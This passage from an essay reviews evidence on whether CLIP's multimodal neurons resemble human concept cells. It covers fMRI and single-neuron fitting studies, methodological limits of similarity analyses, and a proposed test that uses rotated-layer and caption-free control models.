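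The network side has a similar problem. Suppose one neuron fires only for pictures of Spider-Man and another only for pictures of pizza, so that a picture of each gives activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now fires equally for both pictures, yet their cosine similarity is still 0. Comparing layers by such similarities therefore can't distinguish a layer with a Spider-Man neuron from one that spreads the same information over many units. A linear regression that predicts brain activity from a network's activations has the same limitation, because its weights can undo the rotation.

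### Captions or training data

Most studies that fit CLIP to brain activity concern the visual cortex, where fMRI signals are more reliable. *Natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models* reports that features from a ResNet-50 CLIP explained up to 79% of the variance in a voxel's responses to new pictures. These features performed significantly better than those from an ImageNet-trained ResNet or the language model BERT. In *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024), CLIP and SigLIP also predicted brain activity better than DINO, which learned from images alone.

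CLIP trained on far more varied pictures than the models it beat, which might explain its advantage. The study with the 79% figure included comparisons that controlled for the size and diversity of the training data, and it concluded that both captions and diversity matter.

The nine SLIP models allow a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same image collection. They combine three architectures with three kinds of training (images only, captions only, or both). *The perceptual primacy of feeling* used these models to predict how pictures make people feel. The models trained with captions kept their advantage, though the study measured people's ratings and not neurons.

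*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) also compared CLIP-style and image-only training, and controlled for the training data by using the same images. The CLIP models always predicted people's choices better. But the paper cautions that this control is imperfect, since a picture with a caption may carry more information than two altered copies of one picture.

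Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, consider comparisons between networks and brains inherently limited because the networks are hard to interpret. In an earlier version of the study, *Language modulates vision* (2025), they compared CLIP with two other ResNet-50 networks, one trained on category labels and one on images alone. They then added evidence from people with brain lesions and concluded that language influences human visual perception. The lesion evidence is a useful addition because lesions change the brain itself, which comparing models cannot do.

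Others doubt that a network's fit to brain activity reveals much about how the network learned. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) tested 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Many predicted brain activity about equally well despite clear differences in their representations. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

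*High-level visual representations in the human brain* reports that a language model's embeddings of scene captions predicted activity across higher visual areas while people looked at the scenes, so a model may not need images to predict this activity. This could mean that the visual system organises scenes somewhat as language does, or that captions describe the visible world accurately enough for a language model to pick up its structure. If the second explanation is right, CLIP's fit to the brain isn't evidence that language plays a special role.

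### Fits to human single neurons

Researchers have also compared neural networks with recordings from inside the medial temporal lobe. In *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026) recorded from small groups of neurons while 20 patients looked at 500 pictures. They took visual features from ResNet-101 and semantic features from SGPT, a language model.

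In a similarity analysis, 31 of 285 visually responsive channels in the medial temporal lobe (11%) matched the semantic features, about twice the number expected by chance. Wang and colleagues concluded that the brain represents meaning mainly in this region and in the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise what they see. Single-neuron recordings supported semantic coding in the medial temporal lobe. But when Wang and colleagues used linear regression instead of the similarity analysis, 51 channels encoded visual features and 38 encoded semantic ones. The choice of method can therefore change which kind of information seems more common, much as Conwell and colleagues feared.

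*A neuronal code for object representation and memory* analysed 3,173 neurons from the amygdala and hippocampus. Some responded to objects within one region of a network's feature space. In *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, Cao and colleagues found the same for faces, and a neuron's region also predicted its response to new faces.

The meaning of such a region depends on the network. In a purely visual network, Spider-Man's costume and the word "spider" would be far apart, so a cell that responded to both would need two regions. CLIP places them closer together, so one region might be enough. Fitting the same cells with both CLIP and a visual network, using pictures and names, would show whether the cells group things by appearance or by subject. None of these studies compares individual cells with individual CLIP neurons.

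### Shared pressure or selected examples

Supporters of the analogy can argue that brains and CLIP face a similar problem. Both have to connect a person's photographs, drawings and written name, which look very different, and a unit that responds to all of them helps. Goh and colleagues found such neurons in every ResNet version of CLIP they examined, and the earlier Halle Berry model also developed some, though it was trained by a very different method. This argument concerns only what the units respond to, so differences in memory and attention don't count against it.

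*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for shared pressures in general. Chen and Bonner compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched the human brain were the ones that most networks had in common. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain.

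But this result is little help in understanding multimodal neurons. Fewer than ten dimensions are too few to include a separate one for each person or character that CLIP's neurons respond to, such as Spider-Man, Trump and Halle Berry. If networks trained without captions share the dimensions that match the brain, the match also doesn't depend on CLIP's training on captions.

One argument against the analogy is that a few striking matches between CLIP neurons and concept cells are easy to find, because Goh and colleagues had thousands of neurons to choose from and neuroscientists had recorded thousands of units. The shared subjects are also less surprising given that researchers show patients celebrities and famous films they already know, and the web is full of pictures of the same people and films. Nobody has worked out how many such matches to expect by chance.

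A direct test would use the same procedure on RN50x4 as on the patients. Researchers would screen a random sample of its neurons with the same hundred or so pictures, then test the responsive ones with new photographs, drawings, written names, similarly spelled words, lookalikes and associated people. They would count the neurons that respond to both picture and name, and measure how quickly the response falls off for associates. Existing studies found 61 and 86 human units that responded to names, so pooling several studies should provide enough cells for a comparison.

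The test needs two controls. One is the same CLIP layer after a random rotation, which keeps the information but mixes the neurons' activations together. The other is an encoder with the same architecture, trained on the same images without captions. If the original neurons resemble the patients' cells much more closely than the rotated ones do, that would be good evidence that both systems tend to develop such units. If the rotated neurons match equally well, the resemblance probably comes from the choice of examples. If the encoder without captions matches the cells as closely as CLIP does, something may still push both systems toward such units, but captions aren't necessary for it.
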